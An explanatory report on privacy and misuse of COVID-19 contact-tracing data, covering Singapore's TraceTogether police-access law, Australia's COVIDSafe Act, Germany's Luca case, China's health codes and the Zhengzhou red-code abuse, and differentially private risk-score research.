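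Singh argued that the police already had security cameras, witnesses and the contents of suspects' phones, and that convenience was not a good enough reason to risk the public's cooperation in a pandemic. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021), Singh cited a May 2020 survey in which only 49% of respondents accepted tracking of their phone data without consent. Some people reportedly opened the app to enter a building and then switched off Bluetooth. Another opposition MP, Giam, warned in *TraceTogether and police investigations* (2021) that police access could reduce adoption and so weaken the fight against the virus.

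Adoption rose in the month after the disclosure, when 390,000 people joined and 350 asked the government to delete their data. By late February, nearly nine in ten eligible residents had the app or token, according to The Nation's *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether* (2021). This is weak evidence that trust survived, because people expected to need TraceTogether to enter a shopping mall. Registrations also don't show how many people kept Bluetooth on. Singh asked whether the government could measure this, which would have been a better test. Neither the critics' claim that police access harmed contact tracing nor the ministers' claim that it would solve crimes had been shown to be true.

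### The law of February 2021

On 8 January the government admitted its error and promised legislation in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The government introduced an urgent bill on 1 February, and Parliament debated it the next day. The law took effect on 1 March.

The text of the bill is in the Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021). It allows public agencies to use identifiable tracing data only for contact tracing, and overrides any other law that would permit more. This was the exclusion missing in 2020. The exception is for investigations and trials of offences in seven categories:

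- unlawful use or possession of explosives, firearms or other dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing death or life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody, where the person is likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- rape and other serious sexual assault

Only Parliament can change this list. An official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Anyone who receives an improper order for data may refuse it. Tan also said that an inspector or more senior officer would have to make each request and the Criminal Investigation Department would have to approve it, but the bill does not include these safeguards.

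Prosecutors cannot use the data to convict somebody of a lesser offence in a separate trial, but Tan conceded that they could not isolate it when one trial covered both a serious and a minor offence. Some MPs wanted to add more crimes, such as molestation and offences against vulnerable people, to the list for which police can use the data. Tan agreed that the data would help to solve them but refused because of the effect on public health.

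Singh would have preferred to ban police use entirely but voted for the bill, because people's privacy was "better protected with this Bill than without it". Sylvia Lim, from the same party, blamed the uproar on the government's earlier "blanket assurances" (Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*).

Joseph Cannataci, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, later described TraceTogether as an example of "surveillance creep". Umej Bhatia, Singapore's ambassador, objected that the law restricted the police and so could not be function creep (Bhatia (2021), in *Singapore's reply to the letter from Special Rapporteur*). The law did narrow the police's powers. But function creep means using a system beyond its original purpose, which the government had told users was contact tracing alone, and the law let the police use the data for a second purpose for as long as the system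 ran.

### Shutdown and deletion

Singapore's Ministry of Health stopped collecting users' contact lists on 26 April 2022, according to its reply *TraceTogether Data* (2023). SafeEntry check-ins ended in October 2022. In February 2023, the health minister announced that the ministry had deleted all identifiable tracing data from its servers. The government kept the registration details so that it could restart the system if a dangerous variant appeared (Ong, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*, 2023).

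Under the 2021 law, the government had to stop collecting data and delete what it held only after a minister declared the system unnecessary. The declaration took effect on 5 January 2024, more than 20 months after the last upload. By 1 February, the government had deleted the remaining data and registration details, and it dismantled the servers, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

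The police will indefinitely keep the one remaining set of records, from the May 2020 murder investigation, in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence. According to Tan, the request for this data produced nothing useful. In 2021 Balakrishnan told Parliament that data used in investigations would be deleted when the proceedings ended, but the law did not require this. Its deletion duty covers the tracing systems and the copies that agencies used for tracing, not police files.

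### Australia's law against other uses

Australia launched COVIDSafe, an app that worked much like TraceTogether, on 27 April 2020. Within three weeks, its Parliament passed the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose the app's data for anything except a short list of purposes. The list covers contact tracing, keeping the system working, and enforcing the Act itself, with no exception for murder or terrorism. The Act also makes it a crime to upload somebody's data without consent, to decrypt data on a phone, or to refuse a person work, entry or service for not using the app. It overrides any Australian law that conflicts with these prohibitions.

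Under the Act, an agency commits no crime if it accidentally collects COVIDSafe data while lawfully gathering other data, provided that it deletes the app data as soon as practicable and does not look at it. For example, an agency with a warrant to copy a suspect's phone might copy the app's files too.

Australian intelligence agencies incidentally collected data from the COVIDSafe app in its first six months, according to a review by the acting Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees six agencies. A spokesperson said this could happen when agencies execute warrants, for example (iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*). Falk (2020), the privacy commissioner, summarised the review in *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2020*. The Inspector-General found no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data,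 but had not yet checked that the agencies had deleted it, and planned inspections to do so. The finding about use is reassuring, but the incidental collection shows that a law cannot keep tracing data out of police or intelligence hands while the data is on a phone that they may lawfully copy.

Falk's office recorded no complaints about the app in those months. It received 11 enquiries, four of them about organisations that asked people to download or use the app. It contacted an estate agent and a sporting body over possible breaches, and both stopped. COVIDSafe closed in August 2022, and OAIC's *COVIDSafe assessment 5* found that the health department had complied with most of its duties at the end.

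Singaporean MPs raised Australia's approach in the February 2021 debate. Tan replied that every country was different and that Singapore's safety came from its own model of law enforcement, but this did not address whether the police needed the data.

### Luca: a legal ban that did not hold

German federal law also allowed the authorities to use restaurant and bar guests' contact records only for contact tracing, but officials ignored this restriction. Many restaurants and bars collected the records for health offices through Luca, a private check-in app. Luca encrypted each visit so that nobody could read it unless both the venue and the health office cooperated.

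In late November 2021, a man in Mainz fell after leaving a restaurant and died. Police looking for witnesses asked the local health office for the names of guests who had checked in that evening. According to Luca's operator, the health office obtained the restaurant's consent by simulating an infection. The police then contacted 21 people. After the German press reported the case in January 2022, prosecutors acknowledged that the request had no legal basis.

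Singapore's police had the legal power to obtain contact tracing data, but the public did not know this. In Mainz, the law clearly barred police from using such data, but the health office was willing to help them get it, and the encryption protected the data only if the office refused. Australia's law threatened officials in that position with prison, although it was never tested in a case like this.

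### If the app also held symptoms and risk levels

A police power like Singapore's would also cover the data in a decentralised risk model such as COVI's, because the most sensitive data would be on the user's phone. If Bob went to a party and several guests fell ill, investigators could look for evidence that he had a fever that day, or that his estimated risk was high enough for the app to advise him to stay at home. Even if the estimate was wrong, he would appear to have ignored a warning.

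Users who knew the police could obtain their data would have a reason not to report symptoms. In a proactive system, a user who hides a cough sends misleadingly low risk levels to their contacts, whereas a user who switches off Bluetooth in a binary system only removes themselves from it. Volunteers' records in COVI's data trust would also have been exposed unless a law specifically protected them.

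Parliament would have had to broaden the purpose in the Australian Act to cover such an app, and a broader purpose is harder to enforce. The Act defines contact tracing as finding people who have been in contact with somebody who has tested positive. Under that definition, an official could commit a crime by using the data to warn contacts of a person with only a cough, or to train a predictor. Singapore's definition is already broad enough, since it includes people who "could be a source" of infection.

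Singapore's law has a different weakness for a risk model, because its limits cover only data that identifies an individual, and it treats de-identified data as anonymous. The government said that researchers could use such data to study the epidemic (*Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information). This might be tolerable for a list of contacts, but a developer would want health records as detailed as COVI's daily packets, which could still identify people without their names. Neither the purpose limit nor the penalties for misuse would clearly apply to those records.

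Incidental collection would also matter more if the phone ran a risk predictor. COVIDSafe kept its contact records encrypted on the phone, and decrypting them was a crime. A predictor has to read the phone owner's symptoms to calculate a risk, so the phone must be able to decrypt them, and an agency that had copied and unlocked the phone could probably decrypt them too.

COVI's design was better protected against a request like the one in Mainz, where police wanted to know who had been in one restaurant on one evening. A COVI phone would not have recorded that information, so no official could have released it, whatever the law allowed. The developers could not leave out symptom data in the same way, because the predictor needed it.

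## China's health codes, a risk rating that controlled movement

From February 2020, China's health codes rated users' risk as green, yellow or red, and guards at shops, stations and housing compounds used the colour on a person's phone to decide whether to let them in. Singapore required people to check in with TraceTogether, but that system did not rate their risk.

The codes began as local projects. Shenzhen launched one on 9 February with Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, and Hangzhou followed two days later with the payment app Alipay, according to *Living in the era of codes*. Alipay adapted a tool that companies used to monitor employees returning to work. Liu (2021) writes in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* that almost every city had a code by the end of March. Most cities ran their own systems, even after provinces and the central government added theirs,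 and one person Liu interviewed had to register with four in a month. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that the codes were used in more than 300 cities and had at least 900 million users.

### From personal records to a colour

Users entered their name, national identity number and phone number, and answered questions about symptoms, recent travel and contact with infected people. Some cities, such as Shanghai, also required a face scan. Some cities required people to update some of their answers every day, while others never asked for updates.

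The system combined these answers with records that governments and companies already held. Zhang (2022), in *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Health Code Apps*, lists 13 types of data, including:

- test results, fever clinic records, and lists of patients and their close contacts
- location records from phone companies
- train, flight and bus journeys, and border crossings
- neighbourhood committees' records of residents' families and travel
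- temperatures and entry records from public places

In some places, visitors also had to scan a QR code at the entrance. The server stored the visit and sent back the visitor's current colour. The health codes therefore collected the place and hour, which COVI's phones would have discarded for every encounter.

Some governments published their criteria. Shaanxi's COVID-19 leading group office's *关于加强和改进陕西健康码应用的通知* (2020), a notice on the province's health code dated 31 March, gives these:

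| Colour | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Patients, suspected cases, close contacts, and anyone who had been abroad or in a high-risk area in the past 14 days | Hospital treatment or isolation, normally for 14 days |
| Yellow | People from medium-risk areas, people with a fever, dry cough or shortness of breath, and some recovered patients | 14 days at home, or a trip to a fever clinic for people with symptoms |
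| Green | Everyone else | Travel and work, if their temperature was normal |

A temperature above 37.3°C or a cough turned a green code yellow. When officials changed an area's risk level, the codes of people from that area changed colour too. Rules varied between places and over time. In Hangzhou, for example, a yellow code could mean only seven days at home.

A program can apply these fixed rules without machine learning. Meizhou Municipal Government's similar plan, *人员健康管理技术方案*, also sorts people by fixed criteria, and neither document describes a trained model. The codes' creators spoke of "big data", which could simply mean looking a person up in many databases. A trained model may still have been used somewhere, because no government published the software. In September 2022, for instance, Shanghai gave yellow codes to "risky groups" using data from other provinces, but did not explain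 how it identified them (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022)).

The published criteria were also vague. Shaanxi's red and yellow categories each ended with a clause for other people who "need" to be managed at that level, which could cover anyone. The notice didn't explain how the system decided that somebody had been in a high-risk area, or how close they had to have been to an infected person. *Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* points out that phone location data, accurate to 10 to 20 metres, is too coarse to identify close contacts.

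By 2022 the colour reflected more than the risk of infection. Shanghai gave a yellow code to anyone who missed the city's mass testing. These people might have been slightly more likely to have an undetected infection, but the yellow code mainly served to make them get tested.

### What went to the police

In early March 2020, the New York Times published an analysis of the Alipay code's software, which also appeared in The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*. When a user granted access to their data, code labelled "reportInfoAndLocationToPolice" sent their location, city and an identifying number to a server. Later scans at checkpoints also appeared to send their location, which could have allowed authorities to track people over time. The app did not make the connection to the police clear to users, although state media had described the police as an important partner in developing the system. Ant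 Financial, the company behind Alipay, replied that it required developers of such services to obtain users' consent.

The analysis shows that the app sent data to the police, but not what the police did with it. According to *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*, Shaanxi's notice, like national notices, banned any use of the data except for epidemic control. This limit probably did not keep the data from the police, who helped enforce quarantine as part of epidemic control. Consent did not protect users either. *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* (Shen and Wang, 2023) notes that nobody could get a code without agreeing to data collection, and that people without a code could hardly travel.

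### Wrong colours and how to contest them

On 24 February 2020, officials in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, said that more than 50 million people had signed up and that 98.2% of codes were green. About 900,000 people had yellow or red codes. By 27 July, China had confirmed 83,891 cases nationwide (*Apps Against the Spread* (2020)). Quarantine always affects many uninfected people, and some infections went unrecorded, but even if every confirmed patient had lived in Zhejiang, the codes would have confined more than ten people for each confirmed case.

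Some people could not find out why their codes had turned red. Leon Lei, who was 29, was about to return to work in Hangzhou when his code turned red, although his hometown had not been hit especially hard. Officers turned him away at two motorway exits before he got through at a third. Qiangzi, a student in Tianjin whom Liu interviewed, got a red code in mid-March and climbed over the wall of his housing compound to get home. The health code hotline took his appeal but could not tell him what was wrong. His code turned green again at two in the morning, without an explanation.

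Shaanxi had a hotline for complaints and ordered local offices to resolve problems that disrupted people's lives. Its notice did not give people a right to know the reason for their code's colour or set a deadline for a decision. Elsewhere, people asking for corrections overloaded a hotline. Shen and Wang call for transparent rules and an effective way to appeal.

People also became less honest when they were wrongly rated or feared they would be. Lisha, a law student with a chronic cough, reported no symptoms because she did not trust the system to distinguish her cough from COVID-19.

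### Zhengzhou, June 2022

On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Many customers, some of whom lived in other provinces, planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. In June their health codes turned red. They had tested negative, and officials refused to explain the change, according to VOA Chinese (2022). Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reported that some had arrived with a green code, which turned red once the authorities identified them as depositors with a grievance.

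The city's disciplinary authorities announced on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 were in Zhengzhou. The other 871 had never come to the city. They got red codes at home by scanning a Zhengzhou site code that somebody had sent them, so the system must have recognised them by identity and not by where they had been. One depositor told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives registered in the same household had also turned red (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*).

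Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, the two heads of a department in the city's epidemic command centre, had made the decision without authorisation. Three others carried it out: an official responsible for social stability, another who managed the health codes, and a manager at the city's data company (China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*). Feng lost his party title and his post. Zhang received a serious party warning and a demotion, and the other three received lesser punishments.

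The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer records. The party imposed the punishments, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that legal liability would depend on a further investigation. The rules already prohibited what the officials did, but none of the five stopped it. The codes in Zhengzhou turned green only after heavy press coverage.

Two days later, Lei Zhenglong of the National Health Commission told a State Council press conference (2022) that authorities must never change anyone's code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. In early July, several depositors in other provinces again found their codes red. About 400 depositors were planning to be in Zhengzhou that Friday. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that some saw their codes turn green within minutes of calling the city's hotline. The city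 blamed technical problems during an upgrade. That does not explain why the errors affected people with deposits in the same four banks, or why a phone call corrected them so quickly.

By May 2024, Zhang Linlin was party secretary of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau. The appointment drew tens of thousands of comments on the social network Weibo when it became widely known that August (Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024)).

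James Palmer, an editor at Foreign Policy, called Zhengzhou the first clear case he knew of "non-Covid political control" through the codes. Officials may have done the same to smaller groups without anyone noticing. The Zhengzhou case became public because more than a thousand people with the same complaint were in touch with one another.

### The case for the codes and public support

The government argued that the codes allowed people to move. Epidemic control required restrictions, but companies needed their workers back, and a personal rating let the authorities restrict some people instead of everyone (China Daily's *Health Code* (2020)). Lei added that finding sources of infection quickly was the key to control, and that the codes helped identify and manage people at risk.

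The health codes' effect on infections is hard to measure. The exponential growth of cases in China ended in early March 2020, before many cities had a code, so lockdowns and other measures must have been mainly responsible for ending it. The codes could have helped keep infections low afterwards. In the week to 27 July, China recorded only 209 new cases. But mass testing, border controls and quarantine were in force at the same time, and no comparison isolates the effect of the codes.

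Most of the 38 people interviewed for Liu's study in spring 2020 worried more about guards checking the codes too loosely than about the state watching them. Their average age was 29, and all but one had always had a green code. In a survey of adult users in Wuhan and Hangzhou that Shen and Wang cite, almost four in ten supported extensive use of the codes, and very few wanted to restrict or abolish them. Neither study shows much about people the system had shut out. The survey covered only users, and all of Liu's interviewees could use the app, though most knew someone who could not.

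### After the pandemic rules ended

In late 2022, China abandoned its zero-COVID policy, and people no longer needed a green code to enter shops, use public transport or travel between cities. On 13 December, the authorities shut down a separate system that had shown people's travel history, and they deleted its data. Guangdong closed several functions of its health code, including health declarations, and scheduled the data for destruction.

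Some of the codes survived. Guangdong kept its code in operation. Beijing merged its code into a public services app and let residents choose whether to transfer their verified identity. Hainan's code became a bus ticket and a link to duty-free shops. Horwitz and Goh (2020) reported in *As Chinese Authorities Expand Use of Health Tracking Apps, Privacy Concerns Grow* that local authorities had been considering wider uses since May 2020.

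Shen and Wang argue for keeping a voluntary version of the health codes because rebuilding the system in the next pandemic would cost money. This version would keep names, identity numbers and phone numbers but drop the health declarations, which would protect people's medical information. But much of the work of building such a system is getting hundreds of millions of people to carry an official code linked to their identity, so a government that kept the codes could also bring back the checkpoints quickly. China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed in 2021, limits data collection to the minimum necessary, but Shen and Wang point out that it does not define that minimum.

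### Advice and permits

COVI and the health codes both rated how likely a person was to spread the virus. COVI would have kept this rating hidden and used it to choose advice that the user could ignore. A health code worked as a permit, because somebody else checked it and could turn its owner away.

A permit has an advantage over advice, which reduces infections only if people follow it. But enforcement of the codes was patchy. Shops that wanted customers did not always check them, people showed old screenshots, and someone made an app that produced fake green codes. A documentary director who visited more than ten cities told Liu that the code was useless in 95% of the places.

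Errors also do more harm when a rating is a permit rather than advice. A person whose cough comes from an allergy can disregard mistaken advice and go to work, but only an official can change the colour of a permit. Uncertain estimates become a problem too. If ten people have the same low estimate and one of them is highly infectious, an app can advise all ten to be careful for a few days, but a guard has to let all of them in or keep all of them out.

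A permit also excludes people for reasons that have nothing to do with infection. If someone's phone battery dies for an hour, an advisory app stops giving them advice, but a permit system keeps them out of the office. Hanhan, who had returned to Guangzhou without a job, finished quarantine with a broken phone and little money. Without a code he could not use public transport, so he walked more than 20 kilometres to the city centre. Lisha's grandmother had a paper certificate from her neighbourhood office, but she could not use it on the subway.

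A green code did not guarantee entry, because local officials could add their own conditions. Yuejin, a retired teacher, drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities. Neighbours noticed his Harbin number plate, and the local authorities ordered him to stay at home for two weeks until he got the disease control centre to confirm his code.

A permit gives everyone who wants to go out a reason to hide symptoms and, unlike an advisory rating, is worth forging. Users of advisory apps may also hide symptoms. For example, a COVI user who feared an employer's reaction might have hidden a cough.

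Officials in Zhengzhou could abuse the health codes because the codes worked as permits and a central server set their colours. If the codes had only given advice, the depositors could have ignored a false warning to stay at home and protested anyway. If each phone had calculated its own colour, officials could not have turned 1,317 codes red remotely, although they could still have ordered guards to refuse anyone on a list. A predictor that runs on the phone, like COVI's, removes the central control but does not stop others, such as employers, from treating its advice as a permit.

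## Risk scores with a mathematical privacy guarantee

A contact tracing app can warn people only if one user's health affects what another user's phone does, even when each phone calculates its owner's risk. COVI's four-bit risk levels made each message less revealing, but rounding does not guarantee a limit on how much a recipient can learn. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam and the chip company Qualcomm later designed risk scores that guarantee such a limit and tested them in simulations.

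### Reading someone else's score

*Protect Your Score* (Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple attack. Mallory, a malicious user, wants to know whether Bob is infectious. She installs the app, meets Bob once and avoids everyone else. The next day she checks her score. Because Bob was her only contact, any change must come from him.

Mallory can even work out Bob's score. Suppose the app assumes that an infectious person passes on the virus in 5% of meetings. If her risk rises by about four percentage points, his score must have been about 0.8, because 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.

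Encryption and anonymous delivery do not prevent this, because Mallory only reads a number that the app calculated for her. Hiding the number helps only partly. If the app asks people with high scores to get tested, she also learns something about Bob from the request. The researchers assume that Mallory does not want to catch the virus, since otherwise she could wait and take a test.

No tracing app can remove this version of the leak. An app can reduce it only by making its output less reliable. Differential privacy makes it possible to calculate how unreliable the output must be for a given level of protection.

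### Estimating risk by statistical inference

The private method builds on two studies from 2020 that estimated risk without a neural network. Herbrich, Rastogi and Vollgraf (2020), in *CRISP*, model each person as being in one of four states on each day: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet contagious), infectious or recovered. People can only move through the states in that order. The chance that a susceptible person escapes infection on a given day is

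(1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)^*n*

where *n* is the number of infectious people they met that day, *p*₁ is the chance that one such meeting passes on the virus, and *p*₀ is the chance of catching it from somewhere the app cannot see. This is the version for a single type of contact.

Nobody knows the true states, so the algorithm infers them from contacts and test results using Gibbs sampling. It picks one person, holds its current guesses about everyone else fixed, and draws a possible history for that person, such as "infected on day 12, contagious from day 16 to day 23". Histories that fit the contacts and tests better are more likely to be drawn. It then moves on to another person and repeats this many times. If a person is exposed or infectious today in 12 of 100 samples, their risk is 12%.

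Herbrich and colleagues also describe a version that runs on users' phones, and they present it as a privacy benefit that contacts and test results never leave the phone. But Bob's phone has to send Alice's phone its current guess about his infection history, along with his chance of having escaped infection from everyone else on the days he met Alice. One guess reveals little because it is random. Over many rounds, though, the share of guesses in which Bob is infectious approaches his risk score, so a modified app could estimate the score by counting those guesses.

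In a simulation of 1,000 people over 150 days, testing only people with symptoms let about 60% become infected. Quarantining all recent contacts of positive cases produced the fewest infections, but kept about 30% of people at home. Using the risk scores required the fewest days of quarantine for a given number of infections. The simulated epidemic followed the rules that the algorithm assumed, which made estimating risk easier than it would be in reality.

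Baker, Biazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemic mitigation by statistical inference from contact tracing data*, tried their algorithms under harder conditions. The algorithms assumed a very simple epidemic, but the researchers ran them on a detailed simulator from Oxford with households, workplaces and varying symptoms. Every day, the simulated health service tested the people with the highest estimated risk, and people with symptoms could get tests separately. In a population of 500,000, the more accurate algorithm, which used belief propagation, stopped the epidemic after 75 days with 1,000 risk-based tests a day if whole households went into quarantine.

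Belief propagation got its accuracy from richer messages, exchanging about 1 megabyte per person per day, assuming about ten contacts. A simpler, usually less effective algorithm exchanged about 1 kilobyte. Baker and colleagues argued that both were in principle more private than manual tracing, partly because a score combines evidence from many contacts and is hard to attribute to one of them. This argument fails under Mallory's attack because she makes sure that there is only one contact.

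### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two situations that differ in one person's data. Here, *D* is the list of scores that Mallory's phone has received, and *D*′ is the same list with one contact's score changed. A method *f* that turns such a list into a released score is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every pair of such lists and every set of possible results Φ,

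P(*f*(*D*) ∈ Φ) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*f*(*D*′) ∈ Φ) + *δ*

Any result that Mallory might see must be almost as likely if Bob is healthy as if he is infectious. The method ensures this by adding random noise. The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ. When *δ* = 0, the probabilities are equal at *ε* = 0, so Mallory learns nothing about Bob from the score. At *ε* = 1, one may be up to e ≈ 2.72 times the other.

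The number *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Romijnders and colleagues set it to 1 in 1,000. A common rule is that *δ* should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. Here the records are one user's contacts on one day. The simulated people had 15 contacts a day on average and 200 at most.

The limit applies to the odds that a suspicion is true. Suppose Mallory thinks there is a 1% chance that Bob is infectious, which is odds of 1 to 99. Ignoring *δ*, one score released at *ε* = 1 can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, a chance of about 2.7%. If she already thought the chance was 50% because Bob was coughing, the score could raise it to at most 73%.

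The limit weakens when Mallory meets Bob repeatedly. In the worst case, *K* meetings multiply both *ε* and *δ* by *K*:

| Meetings with Bob | Total *ε* | Highest possible suspicion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.6% |

After ten meetings, the guarantee no longer rules out that Mallory is nearly certain, so it has little practical value. However, the table gives an upper limit, and the actual leak can be much smaller.

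### Adding noise to the product

Romijnders and colleagues use the same four states as CRISP but a faster way of estimating them, called Factorised Neighbours. A phone does not know how many of its owner's contacts were infectious, only their scores. It therefore replaces the count *n* with a product. If Alice's contacts on Monday had scores *s*₁ to *s*_*C*, her chance of escaping infection from all of them is

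(1 − *p*₁*s*₁) × (1 − *p*₁*s*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₁*s*_*C*)

Suppose she met 15 people, two of whom had a score of 0.8 and the rest 0. With *p*₁ = 0.05, the product is 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92, so she has about an 8% chance of having caught the virus that day.

The contacts' scores affect Alice's score only through these daily products, so adding noise to one number per day is enough. Anything the phone then calculates from the noisy products is also private, because a calculation that does not use the original data again cannot reveal more about it.

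They multiply each product by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution). The noise has to cover the largest change that one contact can cause, which happens when a score goes from 0 to 1 and multiplies the product by 0.95. The variance that each contact's message must contribute is at least

*σ*² = *a* / (2*Cρ*) × (ln(1 − *p*₁))²

where *C* is the number of contacts that day, and *a* and *ρ* are numbers that follow from *ε* and *δ*. Because the logarithms of the factors add up, the noise from *C* messages also adds up, to *Cσ*². The total has to reach a fixed level to hide one person, so each message needs less noise when there are more of them.

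At *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 1/1,000, *a* is about 15.3 and *ρ* about 0.52. The noise in the logarithm of the product then has a standard deviation of about 0.2, nearly four times the largest effect one contact can have. If Alice had one contact, that contact's message would need all of this noise, but with 15 contacts, each message would need noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

Mallory learns very little from a single meeting under these settings. Her phone limits the noisy product to possible values, which range from 0.95 to 1 for one contact. The product is 0.95, the highest risk, about 54% of the time if Bob's score is 1 and about 44% of the time if his score is 0. Seeing the highest risk would raise a 1% suspicion to only about 1.2%, well below the 2.7% that the guarantee allows.

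The same noise does not hide a large group. If Alice met ten people with a score of 1, her product would be about 0.6, which noise alone rarely produces. The health service also needs only a ranking that puts enough infected people near the top, not an accurate score for each person.

Adding noise elsewhere worked less well. One alternative adds noise to each message before the phone combines them. Another uses a private version of Herbrich and colleagues' sampling method, but each additional sample uses up more of the privacy allowance. This second method performed worst, and the researchers suspect that it either needed too many samples or did not settle on the right answer with the noise added.

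### Fewer infections, but many tests

The main experiment simulated 100,000 people for 100 days in the Oxford simulator, starting with 25 infected. Each day, the 10% of people with the highest scores took a test, and anyone who tested positive isolated for ten days. The researchers measured the peak, the largest share of people infected at the same time. At *ε* = 1, the peak was 1.5 per thousand with their method and 121.6 per thousand with traditional contact tracing.

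This result is less favourable to the new method than it sounds, because the comparison did not use the kind of traditional tracing found in real apps. The researchers made traditional tracing private too, by adding noise to the count of each person's contacts who had tested positive. At *ε* = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6 contacts. Most people with any exposure have only one or two positive contacts, so the noise hides nearly all of the signal. Traditional tracing achieved a low peak when *ε* was about ten times as large. The result shows that the new method works much better under strong privacy, but not that it would prevent 80 times as many infections as an ordinary app.

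The advantage was also smaller in Covasim, an American simulator in which only 2% of people took a test each day. With 100,000 people, the peaks there were 1.0 and 11.6 per thousand. The method still worked at a larger scale, with a peak of 0.2 per thousand among a million people in the Oxford simulator.

The cost of privacy depended on the accuracy of the tests. The table gives the peak number of infected people per thousand, compared with 200 if nobody took a test:

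| False positives / false negatives | No privacy | *ε* = 1, testing 10% a day | *ε* = 1, testing 15% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1% / 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10% / 1% | 0.6 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| 25% / 3% | 0.6 | 46.6 | 0.7 |

The noise added for privacy roughly doubled a very low peak in infections when tests were accurate, but raised the peak from 0.6 to 46.6 per thousand with the least accurate tests. Testing 15% of the population each day instead of 10% brought that peak back to 0.7. Romijnders and colleagues conclude that policymakers can offset the privacy noise with more tests.

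This remedy would require 1.5 million tests a day in a country of ten million people. It would also produce many false positives. If 15,000 of the 100,000 simulated people take a test each day and a quarter of the healthy ones test positive, about 3,750 healthy people start ten days of isolation daily. After ten days, more than a third of the population would be isolating without being infected. Some of the fall in infections may therefore come from keeping healthy people at home. The researchers report the peak but not the number of people isolating, whereas COVI's developers compared their methods at equal mobility to avoid this problem.

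The experiment also makes the task easier by assuming that tests miss at most 3% of infections, far fewer than in COVI's simulator. Baker and colleagues tried belief propagation without privacy noise at miss rates from 9% to 40%, and found that it still stopped the epidemic when tests missed up to 31% of infections. Nobody has shown how the private method performs with tests that often miss infections.

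One of the experiments measured how long the app needs to keep its data. With a window of 7 days, the peak at *ε* = 1 was 133.5 per thousand. It fell to 17.9 with 10 days and 1.0 with 14 days, and keeping the data for 21 or 30 days did not reduce it further. For data minimisation, a regulator could use this kind of result to limit how long apps keep data, although the right limit would depend on the disease.

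### Adding a neural network

*DNA* (Romijnders, Louizos and colleagues, 2024) added a trained neural network to the statistical model, which has only four adjustable numbers and cannot learn more complicated patterns. But a small change in one input can change a neural network's output a lot, and the designers have to know the largest possible change, called the sensitivity, to add the right amount of noise.

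The statistical model's sensitivity is the most that changing one contact's score can change the user's own score. It is provably no more than *p*₁, the chance of transmission in one meeting, however many contacts the user had over the 14 days. With *p*₁ at about 0.02, that is about 2% of the range from 0 to 1. The phone can then add noise once, to the final score, instead of to every day's product.

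The neural network had to meet a similar limit, so its designers used a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how steeply a function's output can change with its input. If the limit is 1, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. The limits of a network's layers multiply, so keeping every layer's limit at 1 or below keeps the whole network's limit at 1 or below. The designers controlled each layer during training and then corrected any small excess.

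The network processes each contact's score and date separately, averages the results and makes a prediction from the average. With *C* contacts, one of them can therefore move the prediction by at most 1/*C*. The app multiplies the prediction by *p*₁ and adds it to the statistical estimate, so the sensitivity of the sum is

*p*₁ × (1 + 1/*C*)

The network adds only 0.5% to the noise for somebody with 200 contacts in two weeks. It doubles the noise for Mallory, an attacker with one contact, so her attack does not become easier.

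The designers trained the network on simulated people and tested it in the Oxford simulator with 10,000 people, 8% of whom took a test each day. At *ε* = 1, the peak was 6.4 per thousand with the network and 52.7 per thousand without it. Both versions were private and used the same statistical model, so the improvement came from the network. These peaks are not comparable with the 1.5 per thousand from 2023 because the population and amount of testing differed.

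The network's advantage shrank under worse conditions. When only half of the people who tested positive isolated, the peaks were 27.2 per thousand with the network and 100.1 with the comparison method. With 25% false positives and 3% false negatives, they were 81.3 and 130.4. The network was trained and tested on separate runs of the same simulator, so, as with COVI's predictor, it is unclear how it would perform in a real city. Training it on real people would require records that the noise in the released scores would not protect.

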